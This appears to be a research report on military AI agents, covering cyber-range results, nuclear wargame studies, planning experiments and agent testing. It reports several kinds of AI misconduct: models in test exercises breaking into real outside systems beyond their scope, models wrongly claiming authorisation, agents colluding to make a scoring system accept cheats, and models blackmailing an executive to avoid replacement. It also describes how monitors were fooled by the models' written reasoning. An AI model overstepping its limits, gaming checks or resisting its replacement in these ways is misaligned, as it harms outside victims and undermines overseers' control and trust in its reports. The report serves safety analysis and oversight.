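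In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the new Anthropic model completed the office range in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It never completed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the parts of that range that resemble an office network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

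In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Its success rate on the office range had doubled to six in ten. This matters to anyone who approves a model for use on or near a control network, because the improvement came from an update rather than a new model.

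With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even at a 30% rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed them. Attempts are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one full-length run at roughly $85 for two earlier Claude models. That July analysis also found that the best downloadable models, whose safeguards users can remove, were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI cautioned that this lag did not show whether such models would match Mythos Preview's jump in capability as quickly.

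The May figures appear to be the latest AISI has published for Cooling Tower, and they probably understate what current models can do. In September, Anthropic did not give AISI its newest model to test before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI also reported in July finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score alone may not show how an agent reached the end of a range.

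Two companies published newer results in October. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does cyber work for the US government, put agents in an isolated lab with real industrial equipment. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

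The security company Frenos tested only planning, giving ten models information about possible targets and asking them to work out the steps to a specific objective. Sabin reported that three of the models produced a working plan in about 90% of attempts, while three that Frenos considered frontier models did so in 18 to 32%. Because Frenos did not name any of the models, outsiders can't tell whether the low scores reflect less skill or more refusals. Both companies sell security services and benefit when customers worry, but their results are consistent with the trend in AISI's.

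Attackers already use AI against real controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) describes an August advisory in which US agencies warned of an "active threat" to a widely used family of Siemens controllers. Unidentified hackers were studying installations in the United States and using AI to write scripts for attacking them. The AI acted less autonomously than in the range tests, since people apparently ran the campaign and used AI to help write their tools.

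### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alert has no consequences for the agent. At a well-guarded plant, an agent that behaved as it does on the range might lose its access within minutes. The test is more realistic for a rural water utility with one part-time technician. AISI has said it is adding defences to future ranges.

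A simulation also contains only the physical safety devices that its builders included. In a real plant, an agent might change a setting and cause no damage, because a float switch cuts off the pump or a relief valve opens. Booz Allen's lab avoids some of this problem by using real machinery. Still, when the safeguards work, moving equipment is much easier than damaging it.

Knowledge of the site is harder to simulate. An intruder who can open a valve also needs to know what it does in that plant, and after 30 years of repairs the plant may differ from its drawings. Range designers ensure that there is a route to the objective, and Frenos gave its models information about the targets. A real attacker starts with neither advantage. However, plant owners may make the missing knowledge easier to steal. CISA warns that gathering operational data in one place for an AI system creates a valuable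 target for intruders, and that network diagrams and safety documents stay useful to them for years. A base that gave an agent all its engineering records to help with maintenance would have collected much of what an attacker needs.

### Harm without an attacker

A controller acts on the command it receives, whatever the sender's purpose. Suppose an agent that helps run an airbase's fuel depot confuses two tanks and raises the filling limit on the smaller one. The tank would overflow, and it would spill the same amount of fuel if an intruder had sent that command deliberately.

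In December 2005, an accidental petrol spill at the Buncefield depot, north of London, caused a vapour explosion that injured more than 40 people. The gauge on a tank had stuck during filling, and the separate high-level switch failed to work, so the tank overflowed.

Where the safety system is sound, an attacker who wants to cause damage will usually be more dangerous than a mistaken agent, because the attacker will try to disable that system and the agent normally won't. But software that looks for intruders may ignore an agent's mistaken commands, because they come from an authorised account. And if 40 bases use agents built on the same model, many of those agents could make the same error in the same week.

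Attacking agents make mistakes as well. A military cyber unit might send an agent into an enemy power company's network with orders and legal approval only to map it. Industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, and Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential operations. In 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had to shut down a reactor after excess traffic on the plant's own network disabled the controllers of two pumps. An agent that scanned too aggressively could cause a similar failure and cut power to a hospital.

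Plant owners can limit the harm from a bad command. They can set the controller to reject any filling limit above the tank's real capacity, and wire the high-level switch directly to the pump, where no agent can reach it. Regular tests of the switch matter too, as Buncefield showed.

If those measures fail, the length of the outage depends on whether staff can run the plant by hand. The agencies warn that people who rely on AI may lose that skill. In a SANS Institute survey cited in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

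## Language models in wargames and staff planning

A mistaken recommendation to a commander does harm only if somebody acts on it, whereas a mistaken command to a fuel pump takes effect within seconds. But the recommendation may concern a much larger matter, such as whether to attack. Researchers study how language models handle such decisions in wargames, where the models play national leaders, and in planning experiments, where software and military staff work on the same problem. Juan-Pablo Rivera and Max Lamparth each led an early study in 2024 that found models prone to escalate simulated crises.

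### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play one another in pairs as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. The two sides moved at the same time.

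The models chose their moves from an escalation ladder, a list of 30 options in order of severity. They saw a verbal description of each option but not the number assigned to it. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture (−5) to complete surrender (−95). The option at 0 returned all forces to their starting positions, and the next eleven ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The other ten were nuclear, and included announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration (125), firing a tactical weapon at a military target (450), threatening cities (850) and attacking the enemy's capital and population (1000).

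The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached a given level. A model's game against a copy of itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | 125 or higher | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne labels the 450 column "tactical use", but it also counts threats at 850 and 950. A leader could threaten cities without having fired anything, so the column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Even so, the models used them readily, while no government has used one since 1945.

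The 1000 column partly reflects an accident rule. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the software would move the choice up by one to three rungs. The chance depended on how much risk of miscalculation the model had reported. The model learned of the accident, but its opponent saw only the harsher move. Accidents happened in 86% of games, and they account for both cases in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out war. It had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other. (Some of the paper's footnotes contradict the main text and describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice.) Only Gemini chose it deliberately, by the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side feared a first strike. The rule is artificial, but it fairly illustrates that a leader who chooses 950 is only one rung from all-out war if something goes wrong.

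No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly, though losing models sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest move chosen was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9%. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

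A simpler explanation is that refusing to concede may have been good play under the rules of the game. On each turn, territory shifted towards the side on the higher rung, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession would therefore usually have brought defeat closer. Threats against cities also gained much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so the scoring favoured a player who had already used one. In several scenarios, the leader was also told that backing down would bring disaster.

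GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it had a median peak of 175 and won none of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it had a median peak of 900 and won 75%. Payne concedes that the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Even so, a tester who saw only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged the model.

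At low levels of escalation, Claude's moves matched its signals 84% of the time, but at higher levels it went further than it had signaled in 60 to 70% of cases. This is a reason to doubt that an agent with a clean record on routine work, like the one Army Cyber Command reports for its agents, will behave as well in a crisis.

### A benchmark with real countries

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) replaced the long game with single questions, asked many more times. The team, from CSIS and the AI data company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear escalation, arms control, the decision to build nuclear weapons and efforts to stop other states from building them. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying which country had to decide and adding sentences that changed the framing. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five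 times, for about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM), and almost all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

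These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because the two studies count different things. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whether a model crossed a given escalation threshold at any point in a game, which averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use on each of 16 independent turns would do so at least once in 26% of games, still well below Payne's 64 to 86%. The threats included in his 450 column explain some of the remaining gap, and opponents who kept escalating probably explain more.

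The benchmark's most useful finding for a military staff is that all five runs agreed on just 43% of the escalation prompts, even though the runs differed only in the order of the options. An officer who asks a model once may therefore get a recommendation that it would not repeat. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different states may be sound strategy. Three models also became more likely to choose nuclear options when the prompt included both a threat to the state's survival and a mention of a nuclear strike.

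### How far the results carry over

A fielded agent might act quite differently from a model in a wargame. Payne's models had no staff to consult and no real population to protect, and their opponents were also language models. The benchmark offered five options, whereas a planning officer can ask for others, and its designers say that the format is not meant to reproduce how anyone uses language models. Most nuclear-armed states have also said that people will keep control of nuclear launch. None of these percentages can therefore be treated as a forecast, and nobody can infer from Payne's table how often an agent in a real headquarters would recommend a nuclear strike.

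The objection that a wargame's rules shape its results is weaker against comparisons between models, because all the models faced the same rules. In Payne's scenario about a wavering alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for all 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. That difference came from the models, so a force that replaces one vendor's model with another's may change the advice its commanders receive, even if both models pass the same tests of skill.

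The objection also has little force when the model is used for wargaming itself. In December, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reported a senior Air Force official's view that AI will transform military wargames. If a staff uses a model to play the enemy and it never concedes, officers could come to expect the same of real enemies. Payne sees great promise in this kind of simulation, provided that researchers first check the models against what is known about how people reason.

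### Staff against software in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared software with human staff more directly in its DASH experiments, which had three rounds in 2025. In the second and third rounds, the software and the staff each produced courses of action, or outline plans for meeting a commander's aim.

The Air Force's own account of the second round, discussed earlier, rated the software about as accurate as people. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, said that the plans in that round "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements can be true if people made as many mistakes as the software did. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported that in the third round, 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with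 48% of those that people wrote.

| Round | Software | People | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, summer 2025 | Seven times faster | No time published | No more mistakes than people, according to the Air Force |
| Second | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | On a par with people in the official account; not all workable, according to the general |
| Third, autumn 2025 | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

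The 97% figure does not show that planning software became reliable between the second round and the third, because the problems had changed and the figure describes one tool out of several, while the 48% describes people as a group. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them unfamiliar problems and about 20 pages of new material to absorb. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The winning tool's developers had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing documents in a form the software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

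The errors in the second round were also hard to notice. The general gave the example of a plan that didn't account for the right sensor in certain weather. An officer needs more expertise to notice that than to reject an absurd plan. The third round may not have tested whether developers had fixed this problem, because the simulation could not fully represent weather. The organisers instead told participants about effects such as a closed airfield.

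The result still matters because stress and unfamiliar problems are normal in war. Software that retains every figure in a briefing could help an exhausted planner. One lieutenant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Using them that way is sensible if the planner has time to correct and complete them.

Experiments continued in 2026. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered a related experiment in June, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) described a two-week round in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. The Air Force does not appear to have published speed or accuracy figures for either. The 2025 rounds also did not measure how often a language model drops or distorts a fact when it summarises intelligence, although Albergotti's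 sources said Claude was mainly used to summarise documents in the Iran campaign.

### Small errors in long tasks

Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the framework the Air Force team uses to produce an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, with an independent 97% chance of success at each, its chance of completing the sequence without an error would be 0.97¹³, or about 67%.

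| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An error rate that looks negligible in a short demonstration can ruin a long task. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step gets through 50 steps about 61% of the time. A modest improvement per step can also make agents much more useful. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises success over 200 steps from 13% to 82%.

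The calculation underestimates how often agents succeed when they catch their own mistakes. If the agent in the 50-step task notices and repairs four out of five errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.2% per step, and it succeeds about 90% of the time. The estimate is also too low when some mistakes do no harm, such as a search that finds nothing and wastes a few seconds.

Errors can also share a cause. Suppose one map in 100 is out of date, and an agent gets every step wrong with an outdated map and every step right with a current one. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but 99 missions in 100 go perfectly and one fails completely. Real agents, including the GPT-5 agent that METR tested, show this pattern to some extent.

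Errors that depend on one another also complicate testing, because testers learn much less from 50 steps of one run than from one step in each of 50 runs. Richard and colleagues cite statistical work showing that testers who ignore this dependence can get the average about right but be far too confident in their estimate.

### When agents pass errors to one another

Dividing a task among several agents creates more places for an error to spread. Suppose a supply agent writes that fuel will "probably" arrive on Tuesday. A coordinating agent shortens this to "fuel arrives Tuesday", and a strike agent schedules sorties for Wednesday. No agent made a large mistake, but the final plan treats a guess as a fact. Richard and colleagues describe how an error can seem more authoritative each time another agent relays it. In the research they review, whether an error grows or fades depends more on how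 the agents are connected than on the error itself.

A group of agents can also produce a bad plan even when every agent does its part correctly. In one of the paper's scenarios, separate subagents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different timetables and different positions for the same forces. Staff officers used to notice such conflicts when they talked to one another, but that informal check disappears when an orchestrator combines the plans.

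There is some experimental evidence that models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Because the attack was deliberate, the experiment does not show how often accidental errors spread. Richard and colleagues also cite a 2026 analysis by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between identical runs. If researchers can't reliably tell whether a design improves a group's performance, they will also struggle to tell how much it reduces the spread of errors.

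### What tests can still support

Richard and colleagues extracted 240 practices from 26 documents on military testing. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them.

| What ordinary testing assumes | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent devises new sequences of actions, and similar requests can lead to different ones |
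| Testers know what the inputs will be | The agent chooses its sources as it works |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | New tools, subagents or an ally's software can join after certification |
| Repeated trials draw on one stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
| Results stay valid until someone changes the software | Stored memories change behaviour with no new version |
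| The goal stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Parts behave as they did when tested alone | Agents receive text from one another that no tester supplied |
| A person can supervise the system | Speed and delegation leave less time to understand and intervene |

The paper locates the problem in the reasoning that connects a test result to a conclusion about the fielded system. That conclusion can be wrong even if the test result is accurate. In the third DASH round, one tool produced workable plans 97% of the time. To conclude that it would do so in a war, someone would have to argue that developers could prepare the data as thoroughly as they did for the test and that real weather would make no difference.

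Richard and colleagues argue that if the methods mature, tests can support narrower claims, such as that an agent works for a defined mission under stated conditions. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars already specify the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. This is harder in war, because an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody listed.

Another claim is that testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks acceptable. They can examine which tools the agent called, in what order and with what data. Reading thousands of logs takes people a long time, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. In one study the paper cites, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate at which judges wrongly approved its work by up to 90%. A model judge can help choose which logs a person should read, but its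 approval is poor grounds for certifying an agent.

It is much easier for testers to prove that a checker blocks every unapproved request to move a unit than to prove that an agent understands a commander's intent. Testers can also run an agent repeatedly to measure how much its behaviour normally varies, so that monitors can detect when it starts to change.

Much of this evidence goes out of date, because an agent's memory grows while it is in service and its developers may add tools or subagents. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified version and running it on samples of live inputs to see how far the fielded agent has diverged from it. They also want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and a rule for when approval lapses. These details would give substance to the Pentagon's promise to test Agent Network rigorously, and Congress could then ask when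 an approval expires and who signed it.

The paper has no experiments of its own and relies on documents and about a dozen interviews. Many of the methods it recommends have not been validated in a command post. It also does not assess how to test human supervision. Approval rates are a poor measure of supervision, because officers approve more recommendations both when the software improves and when they stop paying attention. Recording every rejection and the reason for it would help. A force could also plant known errors among an agent's recommendations during exercises and count how many its officers catch.

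## The 2026 cyber tests in which models attacked real systems

In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents told to attack invented organisations attacked real ones. In the wargames and planning experiments, by contrast, nothing the models chose took effect outside the exercise. The cybersecurity tests were civilian, but they are the best public record of what agents do when people tell them to break into a target and then leave them alone for hours. The Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE agents to do similar work.

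In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research prototype. Agents also targeted real people during a test at the UK AI Security Institute, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three. The fullest analysis is Anthropic's September assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models.

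### The set-up and the damage

Each of Anthropic's tests was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model is given a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information called the flag. A contractor, Irregular, built the environments. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope or limit where the models could look for the flag.

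Anthropic had switched off the filters that block hacking in its released products to measure what the models could do without them. The models still had their safety training. In each run, one agent worked for 10 to 34 hours. Real-time monitoring might have caught the problem, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of such runs afterwards.

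| Model | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security company's credentials to enter its live database | Time ran out while the model was preparing more malicious software |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | The model lost access |
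| Internal research model | Tried to enter several outsiders' systems and got into one | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its computing allowance |

In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had failed to reach or break into its assigned target. Anthropic thinks that all 15 systems that installed the malicious software belonged to security companies that open new packages in isolation to inspect them. Anthropic also found no sign that any model had tried to hide its actions or pursue a goal beyond capturing the flag.

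By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three victim organisations in the first report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

It is hard to say how common this behaviour is. Anthropic's first search found attacks on outsiders in six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. These figures don't give a useful rate, because Anthropic does not say how many of those runs had both a live connection and a target the model couldn't reach. The search also missed the Opus 4.6 case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test, where staff had deliberately allowed internet access.

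### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic initially treated the incidents mainly as mistakes by people. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (The harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The company argued that its own prompts had led the models to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three then under review, had stopped by itself.

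By the end of August, Anthropic no longer thought operational failures were the whole explanation. In September it concluded that the models had been misaligned, and conceded that it had relied too much on the models' statements about what they believed. It now identifies two faults: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing, and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when that could cause harm.

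The operational explanation is correct in that a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, but it does not explain why the models went so far once they were outside. Even the July report acknowledged that a human participant would probably have realized, from the effort Mythos 5 had to make to publish its software, that this was no longer an exercise.

### Evidence of biased reasoning

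Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet was real, publishing the software would be a real attack and not acceptable. In the same reasoning, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners later installed the software, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have interpreted the evidence correctly. Researchers showed other copies of the model the results it had received during the run, one at a time and without the surrounding record. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It described the results as simulated in 72% and did not address the question in the other 27%.

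This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies saw each result without the prompt that falsely ruled out an internet connection, so they had less reason to expect a simulation. They were also answering a direct question, whereas the 1% includes only what the model mentioned without being asked.

A second experiment avoids both problems. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to publish the software, the model acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero when the model published the software. The evidence that the internet was real had grown by then, so the change is hard to explain as an honest response to the evidence.

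Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers told it that its operators would not read the reply, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers this effect small, but it is still a reason not to rely on agents' self-reports at a daily check-in like Army Cyber Command's.

The research model had a milder version of the same fault. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. It took 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy of the model put the figure at 66%. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted the bias when researchers asked about it.

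### Evidence of recklessness

Anthropic tested whether the models acted as they did only because they were mistaken about where they were. If so, better evidence should have changed their behavior. Using a method called resampling, researchers edited the record of a run to add signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, then had the model continue from that point. The share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

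Mythos 5 backed down only when it had unambiguous evidence that the machine it had reached was real. When researchers inserted a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

The UK institute reached a similar conclusion from its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the institute's test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. An armed force therefore cannot assume that choosing another supplier will avoid the problem.

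### What made the models stop

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the two names matched and the test machine could reach it. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given the authorisation, it always answered that it had none.

The researchers replayed the attack with different pieces of added information, and measured how often Opus 4.7 did anything to the company's system.

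| Information added to the record | Any action | Actions beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this changed its behaviour much less than evidence that it lacked authorisation, which had a large effect. Opus 4.7 behaved better than Mythos 5 here because it changed course on a hint, without needing proof. This is still a weak safeguard, since Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or authorisation in its own reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

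The two models' results are not directly comparable, because Mythos 5 received mostly signs that its surroundings were real, while Opus 4.7 also received signs about permission. Without a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope, Mythos 5 never stopped. When Anthropic gave it that reminder, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. If it had taken one turn since the reminder, it stopped in 55% of replays, and after three turns in 40%.

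Anthropic calls this "momentum" and saw the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model. The researchers inserted these reminders into attacks that were already under way, so the result does not show that a limit stated at the start of a mission would lose its effect as quickly. The result is still a reason to repeat the limit at every step, which an orchestrator can do automatically.

Further replays made the research model's behaviour less reassuring than Anthropic had first found it. When restarted from the point where it had originally recognised that a company was real, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued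 indefinitely.

Giving the model a legitimate way to give up worked much better. When researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. In the original run, the early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it from quitting, and it went on to attack an outsider. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent might also find that its target has gone offline, so its developers need to give it a working way to report failure and stop.

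### Newer models and independent checks

Anthropic simulated the incidents to see whether other models would behave the same way. In an impossible capture-the-flag task, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, but both did so more often than Opus 4.7, which predates Mythos 5 and did so in 22%.

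Anthropic warns against treating these figures as forecasts. Another model ran each simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often agents face impossible tasks or unclear authority in ordinary use. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

A model that recognises a test might act worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, but it might also act better because it thinks someone is grading it. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may explain the improvement in newer models, but that the UK institute could not rule out that they behaved cautiously because they had recognised an evaluation. The same uncertainty applies to a low rate of misbehaviour on a military test range.

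Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The agreement gave METR wide access to records and staff for an initial term of eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written on METR's behalf, assessed a different document. It relied only on Anthropic's text, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

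METR and the research group Redwood Research jointly reported on the OpenAI case. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an unauthorised message board, and how agents worked together for days to make a scoring system accept cheats. OpenAI redacted some information that Redwood Research considered important, so the public account is incomplete. The case shows agents cooperating, whereas each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent. This is relevant to military use because armies plan to use agents in teams.

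### How far the comparison with a military agent goes

An offensive military agent would resemble the models in these tests because it would run for hours against real computers and its operators would have to reduce its refusals. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But those filters react to offensive instructions in general, so they would also block an authorised mission, and a cyber unit could not simply leave them on.

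Unlike the tests, a military mission would also have orders naming the targets, trained operators supervising the agent, and a legal chain running from the rules of engagement to a responsible commander. The operators would tell the agent that its target was real, and if it believed them, it could not excuse an attack by deciding that it was in a simulation. These differences are large, so the rates in Anthropic's experiments cannot be applied to a military operation.

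Defining the targets would probably help most. Anthropic thought in July that clearly stating the scope would likely have kept its models off the internet. But XenoSpectrum reports that some of the UK institute's prompts mistakenly prohibited the only intended route to the flag, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack that route in seven of ten such runs. So a cyber unit would still need a gateway like the one in the hospital example.

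An agent can also misidentify a named target. Opus 4.7 was given its target's name but attacked a different organisation with a similar name. A military agent could likewise confuse two companies that share a maintenance contractor, and the lawyers who approved the order would have no reason to suspect the mistake because the order named the right company.

The notice that restrained Opus 4.7 would be of little use in war. Enemy computers also carry notices forbidding unauthorised access, and a military agent has to ignore them to do its job. An agent trained to ignore them may also ignore the same notice on a hospital's server. It would then have to rely on its operator, or on a system the operator controls, for information about who has authorised what.

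Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems over the Mythos 5 record. The system flagged about 1% of the model's actions because it treated everything as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning. When researchers gave the system only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. With the research model, however, the system flagged a problem only because the model had written that it was causing harm. Supervisors therefore need both the actions and the agent's explanation, and need to check the actions separately.

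Military customers could also make the underlying faults worse by asking for agents that interrupt them less. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that rewarded it for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. The other was trained without those tasks and learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and its scores on alignment tests were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

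## Experiments on agentic misalignment and what they imply for armed agents

In the cyber tests of 2026, agents misbehaved in ways that nobody had planned to study, but other researchers provoke misbehaviour on purpose. They give an agent a goal, put an obstacle in its way, and record whether it will deceive or harm people to get past the obstacle. When an agent turns against the organisation it works for in this way, researchers call it agentic misalignment. A 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and others working with Anthropic introduced the term and started this line of work.

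### The company that planned to replace its agent

The 2025 study tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. According to the law professor Salib (2025) in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, each model worked as an email agent at an invented company, usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. From the company's emails, the model learned that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and was about to replace it. In some versions, the emails also showed that colleagues had already failed to change his mind about the replacement.

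Most models tried to blackmail him. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

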